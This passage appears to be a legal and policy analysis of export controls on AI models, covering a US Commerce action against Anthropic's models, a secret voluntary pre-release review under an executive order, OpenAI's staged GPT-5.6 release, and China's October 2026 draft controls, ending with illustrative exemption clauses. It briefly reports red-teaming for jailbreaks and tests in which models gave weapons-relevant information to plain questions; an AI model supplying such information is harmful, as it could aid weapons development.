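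Eleven days after the FedEx decision, the same court applied this test to a Chinese textile company that Commerce had put on the Entity List over forced labor in Xinjiang. The company argued that ECRA's provision on the list mentions threats such as weapons and terrorism but not human rights. Writing for the court in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022) rejected this argument. He relied on a clause that lets Commerce take any other action necessary to carry out the act, unless another law forbids it, and he gave the government extra deference because the case involved foreign policy and national security. He drew no conclusion from a pending bill that would have added human rights abuses to the provision. Legion would have faced a similar problem if it had cited the Remote Access Security Act as proof that Commerce lacked power over hosted models.

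The Changji decision also creates a problem for the most obvious objection to Lutnick's letter, which is that a rule about the GRU does not justify a ban on Canadians. The military-intelligence rule is a regulation, and Katsas doubted that an agency's failure to follow its own regulations can ever be *ultra vires*. A judge might therefore agree with the objection but lack the power to lift the ban.

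Objections based on ECRA itself would have a better chance. The statute says fairly specifically that interim controls are for technology identified through the interagency process. Legion could also have invoked the statute's definition of an export as a limit. But Commerce would have needed only one valid ground for the letter, so Legion would have had to defeat both grounds or persuade the court that access was not an export.

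ECRA does not rule out constitutional claims. FedEx argued that strict liability for aiding a violation denied it due process, and the trial judge considered that claim before rejecting it. A customer might argue under the First Amendment that the government had cut off the customer's access to information, though this argument would be new for a hosted AI model. Another option for Anthropic was to keep serving foreign customers and contest any penalty afterward. Few companies would take that risk, because Commerce could treat each transaction as a separate violation.

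### The terms of the withdrawal

Lutnick addressed the June 30 letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick based the withdrawal on a new assessment of diversion risks and on several commitments by Anthropic. The company had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it would release current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. He wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

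In its announcement, Anthropic promised government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. It also promised to notify officials quickly of serious ways around its safeguards and to provide computing power for government research.

Anthropic has begun to draft a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for judging how serious such a flaw is. The current proposal scores a flaw on four things: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the flaw behind the June letter would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same things. A shared scale would at least give Commerce and a developer specific criteria to argue about before a shutdown.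 However, it would be voluntary, and Commerce could act regardless of the score.

Anthropic can export both models without a license for now, but that permission is less secure than a safe harbor. Commerce could end it with another letter, and some of the conditions concern models Anthropic has not yet built. Other developers have no more protection than Anthropic. At the July hearing, according to S&P Global, Kessler warned that BIS could restrict a model if its developer ignored the voluntary process in the president's June 2 executive order.

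## Voluntary government review before release

Since June 2026, US government policy has been to review powerful models before release if their developers agree. Commerce can demand a license for a model within days of its release, so developers have good reason to find out beforehand whether officials object. The government has not publicly promised that participating developers will avoid a later license requirement. Anthropic let government testers examine Fable 5 and still received Lutnick's letter. OpenAI avoided a letter over its next model, GPT-5.6, but only after agreeing to withhold it from most customers.

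### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Much of the order is about protecting government computers from AI-assisted attacks. Section 3 concerns new AI models that count as "covered frontier models", a term the order doesn't define. According to the Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold using classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities".

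A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would therefore probably not be covered. A developer could count its own training operations to find out whether the 2025 rule on weights covered its model, but it has to ask the government whether the order does, because it can't see the tests.

The order required officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of government access, which industry representatives said would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

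The 30 days in the order come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", so the public may wait longer. Press reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. OpenAI spent 13 days with its partners before launching GPT-5.6, and a company that did the same after using the full 30 days would launch 43 days after giving the government the model. The order does not treat a model as cleared if the 30 days pass without an objection.

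Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what officials can do under section 3, but Commerce's power to license exports comes from ECRA. Section 5 preserves every agency's existing legal authority and provides that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. Anthropic therefore could not have relied on section 3(c) to defeat Lutnick's letter.

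BIS has no role of its own in the review. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, lead the work with developers and consult Commerce through its standards institute, NIST. Even if the NSA were satisfied with a model, BIS could still decide that exporting it was too risky. An advisory opinion does not bind BIS either, but it comes from the agency that would require the license.

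Government help in choosing partners is not an export license either. Suppose officials and a developer agree that a Canadian power company should have early access. The developer could send the company the weights without a license today, but if BIS imposed a license requirement on the model, the officials' agreement would not satisfy it.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the August 1 deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On August 4, White House staff went over it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini called the text the companies saw a draft and found it unclear whether it was final (*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

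The White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The public therefore does not know how the government defines a covered model, how the review works or whether participants receive any assurance about export controls.

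Any assurance for developers may be in the rules on confidentiality. The order requires "use" and "nondisclosure" protections for models that developers hand over. A strict limit on use could stop the government from relying on its test results to justify a license requirement. A weaker limit might only stop officials from passing trade secrets to competitors, in which case a developer that cooperates may be giving Commerce the evidence for a letter imposing that requirement.

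Taking part has other drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-teaming results. It also warns that collecting these details in federal systems could attract attackers.

Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them, and because the tests might help hackers. These reasons don't apply to the procedural rules, such as who makes the decision and what happens when the 30 days end. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

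Keeping the framework secret also favors companies that saw the preview. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. These developers may most need to see the framework, because they cannot withdraw a model if officials object after its release.

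Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models even if BIS adds no export control. The administration told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while the order took effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A developer whose model did well in a review may therefore have no published finding to cite if Commerce later changes its position.

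### Fable 5 after government testing

Anthropic and OpenAI had been letting the government test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

According to Anthropic, as reported in Quartz (2026), the US government, the UK institute and other organizations red-teamed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for thousands of hours before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. Lutnick sent his letter three days after the launch.

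The testing did not protect Anthropic from a license requirement. But it took place before the framework existed, so the company had not completed the review that the order describes. It is also not known whether any official told Anthropic that the government was content with the launch, and a tester who finds no serious flaw can still think the model is too dangerous to sell.

A government would not sensibly promise never to restrict a model that had passed a test, since someone may find a new flaw the next day. It could more realistically promise to raise the problem with the developer first and allow a reasonable time to fix it. According to Sacks, the administration did ask for a fix, but Anthropic, which thought the flaw minor, refused. Without agreed criteria for how serious a flaw must be to warrant action, they could have had the same argument after a full 30-day review.

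### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the Fable shutdown. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model on June 24 with Lutnick, who reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

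The limited release began on June 26. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the partners as organizations "whose participation has been shared with the government". According to Quartz (2026), Altman told employees in a memo that there would be 20 partners at first and that the government was approving access customer by customer. Requiring approval for each customer is much closer to a license than giving officials a list, which is a form of notice. According to teiss, Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

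The strongest model in the series, Sol, gave officials some reason for caution. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, it was competitive with Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. It also found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, though it did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

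But the limits also applied to two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which it already sold, so customers had to wait for a model that was apparently not much better than an existing one. If there had been a published threshold, OpenAI might have been able to show that Terra fell below it.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released all three models publicly on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

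OpenAI fared better than Anthropic. Its public launch was 13 days late, but its customers, unlike Anthropic's, did not lose a model they were already using. This is the best evidence that engaging with the government early is useful, since it lets a developer negotiate before its customers depend on the model.

The comparison does not prove that the preview made the difference. OpenAI accepted the government's request just after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Anthropic also had a separate dispute with the Defense Department, which was trying to label it a "supply chain risk". OpenAI may have avoided a letter because it agreed to the limits, because its safeguards were better or because it had a better relationship with the administration. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI received no promise about the future, and Commerce could have sent it a letter the day after the launch.

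### Releases since August

Google had also shown the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, announced on July 21, before release. Much less is public about how officials have handled releases since the White House finished the framework. Anthropic, for example, has released Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 since August, but outsiders have not seen the framework, so they cannot tell what review either model should have had under it.

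A company that receives a letter or agrees to delay a model may never mention it. A launch that looks uneventful could mean either that the government had no concerns or that the developer had already dropped a feature or excluded some customers. A smaller company therefore can't learn much from these releases about what it would have to do to satisfy officials.

### Whether the review amounts to licensing

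The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created an involuntary preapproval system in practice, and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion and considers the action against Anthropic an implicit threat to every later developer. Kessler's July warning to developers who ignore the voluntary process made that threat largely explicit.

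The review goes further than export licensing by restricting sales of access between American companies. BIS cannot require an export license for those sales when no foreign person is involved, but the limits on GPT-5.6 kept out most American customers as well as foreign ones. OpenAI also had no formal decision to challenge, because it had officially agreed to the limits. A developer that receives a BIS letter can at least try to contest it.

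Critics also worry about favoritism. The Center for American Progress says officials could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release a similar one, and nobody outside would know why. It gives no example of this happening under the framework. But PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". A company would find it hard to prove unfair treatment under such a system.

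The case for informal review is that it is faster and more flexible than formal rules. The government reviewed GPT-5.6 and ended its involvement within two weeks of the preview. BIS took almost four years to write its rule on hacking tools after the 2017 Wassenaar changes, and its computing threshold for model weights was out of date within two years. The NSA can change its classified tests whenever models improve. Before the order, the James Madison Institute argued that the government could achieve its aims through voluntary testing, without coercive power over developers.

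The speed is an advantage, although a small company may not be able to keep a team of experts in Washington to get the same result. The flexibility mostly benefits the government, which can change its requirements without telling anyone outside the process. The James Madison Institute's argument also supports testing without coercion, but since June developers have known that refusing a request could lead to an export control.

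The critics are largely right about how the system works in practice for companies with the most capable models. These companies have no legal duty to take part, but they would take a considerable risk by launching over the government's objection. They should probably use the review to learn about objections early, and they should not tell foreign customers that it guarantees access.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to create that power openly, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overturn a restriction.

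## China's October 2026 draft controls on AI models

China also wants to require licenses to export its most powerful AI models, but it does not plan to restrict foreigners' use of them over the internet. Its commerce and science ministries published draft controls in Announcement No. 48 on October 16, 2026. Under the draft, a developer would need a license to post a powerful new model's weights, although officials would grant it automatically. This matters outside China because the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

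### A draft list and a duty already in force

The two ministries keep a catalogue of technologies that companies cannot export ("prohibited") or can export only with a license ("restricted"). They have revised it several times since 2001. In July 2025, for example, they added methods of extracting lithium and gallium and removed restrictions on traditional Chinese building techniques, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*.

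In Announcement No. 48, the ministries propose adding 40 technologies to China's export control lists: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine (commerce ministry, 商务部, 2026). Fourteen would go on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list, according to the ministry's answers to reporters, reprinted in 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). As of October 28, the ministries had published no amended draft or final catalogue, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). Public comments closed on November 15, and it is unclear whether the ministries have since settled on a final text.

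One part of the controls is already binding. Since October 16, anyone who wants to export one of the 40 technologies has had to register first on the ministry's website. This requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. It applies when a company sells ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases. It also covers exports that had begun by October 16 but were not complete.

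The rule on foreign control would apply to deals like Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a company that makes AI agents. The Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that Manus developed its technology in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. In April 2026, Chinese investment reviewers ordered the parties to cancel the deal, and in August Manus confirmed that it was over.

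Registration is not a license, as Token Runner points out, and the announcement sets no waiting period. The exporter provides its own details and the recipient's, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. But exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and a mistake could put them in violation of the rules on technology exports. Since September 15, officials have been able to stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country for breaking those rules if the violation may endanger industrial or technological security, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*.

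### Which models the draft would restrict

A large model would be restricted if it met any one of three tests:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights); or
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The ministry treats installing a restricted model on foreign servers as a technology export, so the control evidently covers model weights. The US rules leave open whether weights are covered.

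The parameter test is the easiest to apply, because anyone who has the weights can count them. The ranking test could catch efficiently trained models that a compute threshold would miss, but it is much less predictable. A developer can't control what its competitors release, and its rank can vary greatly from one evaluation to another, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's did. Kimi's rank makes no difference because its 2.8 trillion parameters already put it over the parameter limit, but rank could decide whether a smaller model needs a license. An unreleased model may have no public ranking. If it is also below the other two limits, its developer could argue that it is unrestricted, even if private tests show that it is among the best in the world.

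Rong counts Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as over the parameter limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below it but ranks in the top ten. The ministries have not named any models.

A model of any size can also fall under the controls because of its training data. The draft would prohibit exports of models offered as a service if they were trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in its data security law. It would restrict exports of models trained on the less sensitive "important data". These tests could be harder to apply than the numerical ones, because a developer that trains on trillions of words may not know everything in the text.

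The other AI entries cover several kinds of technology:

- **Agents.** An agent system would be restricted if, for example, it can break a job into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once or use at least 200 outside tools, with minimum levels of accuracy. It would be prohibited if its main use is in critical infrastructure, defense or core government work.
- **Chips and clusters.** The draft would restrict designs for AI chips made at 14 nanometers or below, and technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. Companies could still sell finished chips abroad, according to 荣.
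- **Hacking.** Technology for using AI to write and mutate malicious code would be prohibited, and technology for using AI to find software flaws would be restricted.

### What the draft would leave open

The table shows how the draft would treat common ways of sharing a restricted model, based on the announcement and the ministry's answers to reporters.

| Activity | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
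| Sharing a model or method that is already public | Outside the controls |
| Posting the weights of a new model | Automatic license |
| Selling access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Putting a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Running the model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic license |
| Installing it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary license |
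| Joint research using foreign resources | Automatic license |
| Other academic exchange | Not addressed |
| Testing by foreign outsiders | Not addressed |

Under China's 2001 regulations on technology imports and exports, officials have 30 working days to consider an application for an ordinary license, and the company cannot begin substantive negotiations with its customer until they approve it. After the two sides sign a contract, officials have another 15 working days to decide whether to issue the license. A developer that had to do this for every open release could fall months behind its competitors.

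The announcement excludes technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The proposed controls therefore do not cover the weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. The 2001 regulations have no general exemption for published technology, so this exclusion would depend on a catalogue that the ministries can revise.

New open releases would need the automatic license, which the ministry expects to issue more or less as soon as a developer files. This resembles the American encryption rules of 2000, under which people could post source code once they had emailed the government. But a Chinese developer would still need an official to issue the license, and the ministry could withhold it if a model worried it. The ministry would also learn about every major release before the weights were public, when it could still stop them from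 spreading. Prohibited technology presumably would not qualify for the automatic license, so a developer could not use an open release to export a model trained on core data.

The ministry's answers do not make clear whether publishing a restricted method for the first time in an academic paper requires a license. The exclusion covers papers that are already public, and the automatic license covers "open-sourcing". A researcher in Beijing who wanted to publish such a method without any code would have to ask whether that counts as open-sourcing.

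The ministry mainly considers whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. A customer in Jakarta who uses a model hosted on servers in Hangzhou receives answers but not the technology, so the developer needs no license. Commerce largely ignored this distinction in its June order against Anthropic. The ministry's treatment of hosted models is also more generous than Chinese companies might have expected. In July, officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by AsiaOne.

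The exclusion for hosted access has a weaker basis than the one for published technology, because the ministry stated it in answers to reporters and the main text of the announcement does not mention it. Developers would be safer if the ministries wrote it into the final catalogue.

The location of the servers also matters, as it does under the US chip rule. To serve customers from a data center in Singapore, a Chinese developer first has to send the weights there. It can get an automatic license if it owns the cloud. It's less clear whether it can get one if it rents servers from a foreign company, because the ministry mentioned a company's own cloud only as one example of a case where the risk is relatively controllable.

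**Academic exchange.** The draft has no equivalent of the American exclusion for fundamental research or the European exemption for basic science. A professor in Beijing who sends unpublished weights to a co-author in Boston might qualify for the automatic license for joint research, but the ministry has not said whether ordinary collaboration between universities counts. Teaching foreign students in China looks safer, because the ministry's test is whether technology leaves the country. A French student who opens a restricted weights file in Beijing has probably not caused an export, but taking the file home to Paris could be one.

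Foreign testers could examine a Chinese model through an API without a license. The developer would need a license to give them the weights, unless the ministry accepted the work as joint research. The proposed restriction on technology for finding software flaws may cause more trouble. A Chinese security company that gave a foreign partner its AI bug-finding system could need a license, even if the partner only wanted to fix its own products. A report of a single flaw is probably not covered, because it describes what the system found rather than how the system works. But neither the announcement nor the ministry's answers include an exemption for vulnerability disclosure like the one the Wassenaar members adopted in 2017.

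### How developers and lawyers have responded

DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within days and went ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article by 玉渊谭天, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange on October 23 that it had registered.

It was not obvious that developers had to register for an open release. The form has fields for a recipient, a destination and an expected price, and a developer that posts weights for the whole world has none of these. But an open-source license permits people abroad to use the technology, which is one of the cases that require registration. Two leading companies have registered on that basis, so others would be unwise to assume that they don't have to. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, so on this reading it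 should have registered too.

Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at the Dacheng firm in Beijing who took part in discussions of the draft, told 玉渊谭天 that officials had kept adjusting the AI entries to reflect the industry's progress and had adopted many of the companies' suggestions. They now mainly want clearer instructions on how to comply. 玉渊谭天 itself argues that numerical limits spare companies from guessing what regulators want. That is fair for the parameter limit but much less so for the top-ten ranking, because the ministries have not named the evaluations it would use.

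Chinese analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) expect that the catalogue will not impede international exchange. 荣 more bluntly describes the draft as the start of a stage in which China puts "technological sovereignty" first. Both views could be right, since most companies can operate as before while the government gains a say over the transfers it cares about most.

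### Why open release matters more in China

A Chinese restriction on open weights would have a greater effect than an American one, because it would cut off access to the best models that anyone can download. Foreign users could turn to American open models, but those are further behind the best closed models than Chinese ones are. Companies that run Chinese models on their own machines could keep the versions they have but would stop receiving better ones.

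China has strong reasons to keep releasing models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that China cannot buy as much advanced hardware as the United States, so it compensates by publishing models and letting developers around the world improve them. This partly offsets American chip controls. Under a strict licensing system, China would lose part of that advantage.

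In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for open source but also for AI to remain secure and controllable, as Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Writing two months before the draft, Webster thought that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. An automatic license postpones that decision. Officials can approve every release for now and become stricter later by taking some models out of the automatic procedure, without writing a new rule.

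Such a change could also affect American export controls. If BIS revived the 2025 rule's exemption for closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, Chinese officials who delayed an open release could also delay the exemption of an American company's closed model.

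## How exemptions for AI models could be written

China's ministries would let a developer post new weights after filing a form and receiving an automatic license. American developers have to rely on an untested reading of section 734.7 to do the same. The eight cases differ as much on most other points. The table compares what each offered a company that wanted to avoid a license. BIS has to prove the violation in a penalty case, but a company that relies on an exemption needs evidence that it met the conditions. The fifth column shows who would have to find that evidence.

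| Case | Form of exemption | Trigger | Notice or approval | Who needs the proof | Can an is-informed letter override it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published code and weights | Exclusion | Anyone can get the item and pass it on | None, except an email for some encryption | Publisher | Not once the item is public |
| Fundamental research | Exclusion | Intent to publish, with no disqualifying restrictions | None | Researchers | Not for results; yes for a model that a company lends |
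| Security testing | Unlisted status for reports of flaws; License Exception ACE for tools | Recipient and purpose | None | Exporter | Yes |
| Hosted software | BIS opinions that use is not an export | Software stays on a US server | None | Provider | Not if the opinions are right; Commerce acted otherwise in June 2026 |
| 2025 rule on weights (repealed) | Exclusion for published weights; unlisted status for weaker closed models; exception for allied companies | Publication, training operations or headquarters | None for the first two; security conditions for the third | Developer, partly from competitors' figures | Not for published weights; otherwise yes |
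| June 2026 order | Waiver for named partners | A place on Commerce's list | Approval | Anthropic | Commerce could change the list at any time |
| Voluntary US review | No known exemption | Classified tests | Approval in practice for the GPT-5.6 preview | Developer, which cannot see the tests | Yes |
| China's draft | Exclusion for public technology and hosted use; automatic license for new open releases | Publication, or where the model runs | None if excluded; otherwise a filing and a license | Developer | Not applicable; the ministries can revise the catalogue |

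### What each choice costs

The most dependable exemptions rest on facts that a developer can check alone, such as whether a model has been posted publicly or a server is in Virginia. The repealed exemption for weaker closed models instead depended on how efficiently someone else could have trained a rival, and the voluntary review depends on tests the developer has never seen. But easily checked facts don't show what a model can do. A government that relies on publication alone accepts that some dangerous models will be exempt, such as one that finds flaws in power-grid software.

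Giving notice can take minutes, as it did for encryption authors who emailed the government after 2000. Officials learned from these emails what was in circulation but had no chance to stop it. If a developer needs approval, officials can stop a release, but they can also stall it by not answering, which troubled the judges in *Bernstein*. One compromise is to set a deadline and treat the release as approved if officials haven't answered by then. Executive Order 14409 limits the government's early access to 30 days but has no such rule.

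Because civil liability is strict, an exemption also has to settle who is liable for an honest mistake. Under ACE, an exporter loses the exception over misuse by other people only if it knew or had reason to know what they would do. That protects a company whose customer lies to it, but it also gives the company a reason not to ask many questions, so the rule relies heavily on BIS's guidance on red flags.

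BIS could undo any of the exemptions in the table, several by sending a letter and the others by amending its regulations. It could promise in the EAR not to send letters about exempt activities, but after the *Changji* decision a company might be unable to enforce that promise in court. A company would be safer under a statute providing that Commerce "may not" require a license, since courts will enforce a clear and mandatory prohibition. Sanctions law has such a prohibition for informational materials. The Harvard Law Review compares it with section 734.7 because both protect free access to information, but BIS can amend section 734.7 whenever it likes, while the sanctions provision was written by Congress. However, Congress would also be slow to repair a bad statutory exemption.

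### Proposals since 2025

Several critics of the June order want Congress to act. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that only legislation would bind the next administration as well as this one. Rozenshtein wants a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. He points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for something similar days before the letter arrived. Amodei's proposal would let the government block a model found "in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks", and would include protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

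Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, suggests tests for any such framework. People should be able to know the rules and adjust to them in advance, officials should act only where they have clear authority, and like cases should be treated alike. He thinks the June order did badly on all of these. The tests are also useful for exemptions. For example, a waiver for a private list of partners fails the last one.

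**First Amendment safeguards.** Vagle thinks it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should have First Amendment protections anyway. The obvious candidates are the *Freedman* safeguards, which the *Bernstein* panel applied to encryption. They would require the government to go to court quickly if it wanted to stop a release.

Scholars disagree about whether the Constitution requires these exemptions. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, distinguishes weights from source code because people use code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct machines. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also argue against First Amendment protection for weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* predicts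 that courts will be fairly deferential toward rules aimed at hazardous capabilities. Another Lawfare essay argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" and that restrictions on them should face the strictest review. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

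Vagle's approach looks sensible whether or not weights are speech. Safeguards would delay the government by a few weeks and be somewhat inconvenient, but a court could strike down a licensing system without them in its first lawsuit if weights are speech.

Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, it could publish a control in the 0Y521 series of temporary entries. Every developer would then know what level of capability concerns the government. BIS used the series for AI in January 2020, when it listed software for training neural networks to analyze geospatial imagery and required a license for exports to every country except Canada. An entry lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent ECCN, so the series suits a technology that changes this fast.

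A public entry would be a large improvement on private letters. BIS could write it quickly and attach exceptions for research or testing. But the entry would apply to weights and would not settle whether using a hosted model is an export. Adversaries could also infer from the published thresholds roughly what the government fears, and developers could aim just below them.

The most detailed proposal is an exception for people who test models for biological risks. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) notes that many of the best biosecurity experts are not American. A tester who tries to get a model to explain how to make a pathogen may produce technology that is on the control list, even though the model is not. Showing that technology to a Canadian colleague in San Francisco could then be a deemed export. A license can take a month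 or more, while laboratories try to finish their tests in weeks. OpenAI made the same complaint to the White House in October 2025 and asked for general authorizations to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Bloomfield and colleagues want an EAR license exception for approved organizations and a matching exemption in the State Department's arms rules. They suggest conditions such as limiting testers to people from low-risk countries, biosecurity protocols, staff screening, records that officials can inspect, and periodic audits. They also ask BIS to confirm that good-faith testing does not break the separate rule against Americans assisting weapons programs. An American tester who gets a model to describe a weapon has no official assurance on that point, though the question ought to be easy for BIS to answer.

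**Rules for a model's replies.** In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel describe tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without trying to get around their safeguards. Every model gave information that the arms rules would probably control in at least one category of weapon. The institute did not build anything to check the answers. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that a hosted model's provider is probably the exporter of such a reply, and could be strictly liable even if a user tricked the model.

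No company could meet that standard, since nobody can classify every reply in real time. One proposal is that agencies instead require more effort for the most sensitive technologies and less for ordinary dual-use ones, and consider whether foreign models can already provide the same information. This is reasonable policy, but it becomes a safe harbor only if the agencies say how much effort is enough.

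### Sample wording

The clauses below are illustrations that no agency has proposed, and a real rule would need more definitions. They assume that BIS has published criteria for a "high-risk model", perhaps in an 0Y521 entry, and that Congress has enacted the clauses so that they bind Commerce. An activity that does not fit a clause would need a license only if the ordinary rules required one. Treasury sanctions would still apply.

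**Publication (illustration)**

> Model weights are not subject to the EAR once any member of the public can download them without individual approval and may pass them on. Posting weights for this purpose is not an export, and neither is sending copies to hosting companies during the preceding 48 hours. The developer of a high-risk model must notify BIS 14 days before the first of these steps. BIS may prevent the release only by obtaining a court order within those 14 days, and must prove that the release would create a serious danger that existing public models do not. A developer's failure to notify BIS does not affect people who download the weights.

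**Research (illustration)**

> A research institution may give a foreign collaborator access to unpublished weights without a license if the owner of the weights consents, a written plan states the research question and the results the group will publish, and the weights stay on a system that logs access and blocks copying. This clause does not cover a collaborator who works for an organization on the Entity List or for a military or intelligence service of a country in Group D:5 or E. Research still counts as fundamental research if the group delays publication by up to 90 days so that a developer can fix a flaw.

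**Testing (illustration)**

> A developer may give an outside tester access to a model, with or without its safeguards, on servers the developer controls, and may share the technology needed for the tests. The developer, the tester and anyone responsible for repairing a flaw may exchange findings, model replies and proposed repairs. The developer must record who owns the tester and what it will test. The tester must screen its staff and keep records for five years. This clause does not apply if the developer knows or has reason to know that the tester will misuse the access or share it with a military or intelligence service of a country in Group D:5 or E. Testing under this clause does not count as support for a weapons program.

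**Hosted access (illustration)**

> Using a model whose weights stay on servers in the United States is not an export, reexport, transfer or release of the model, whatever the user's nationality or location. The provider is not liable for a reply that contains controlled technology if the provider maintained the safeguards that BIS has specified and acted promptly once it learned of the reply. To rely on this clause, the provider must verify the identity and ownership of any customer whose total use across linked accounts exceeds a volume that BIS publishes.

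**Individual letters (illustration)**

> BIS may not use an individual letter to prevent publication. It may use one to require a license for activities under the other clauses. The letter must describe a specific danger and give the company two working days to comply, and BIS may not penalize the company for relying on a clause before that deadline. The requirement lasts for a single period of 30 days unless BIS publishes a rule that covers every comparable model.

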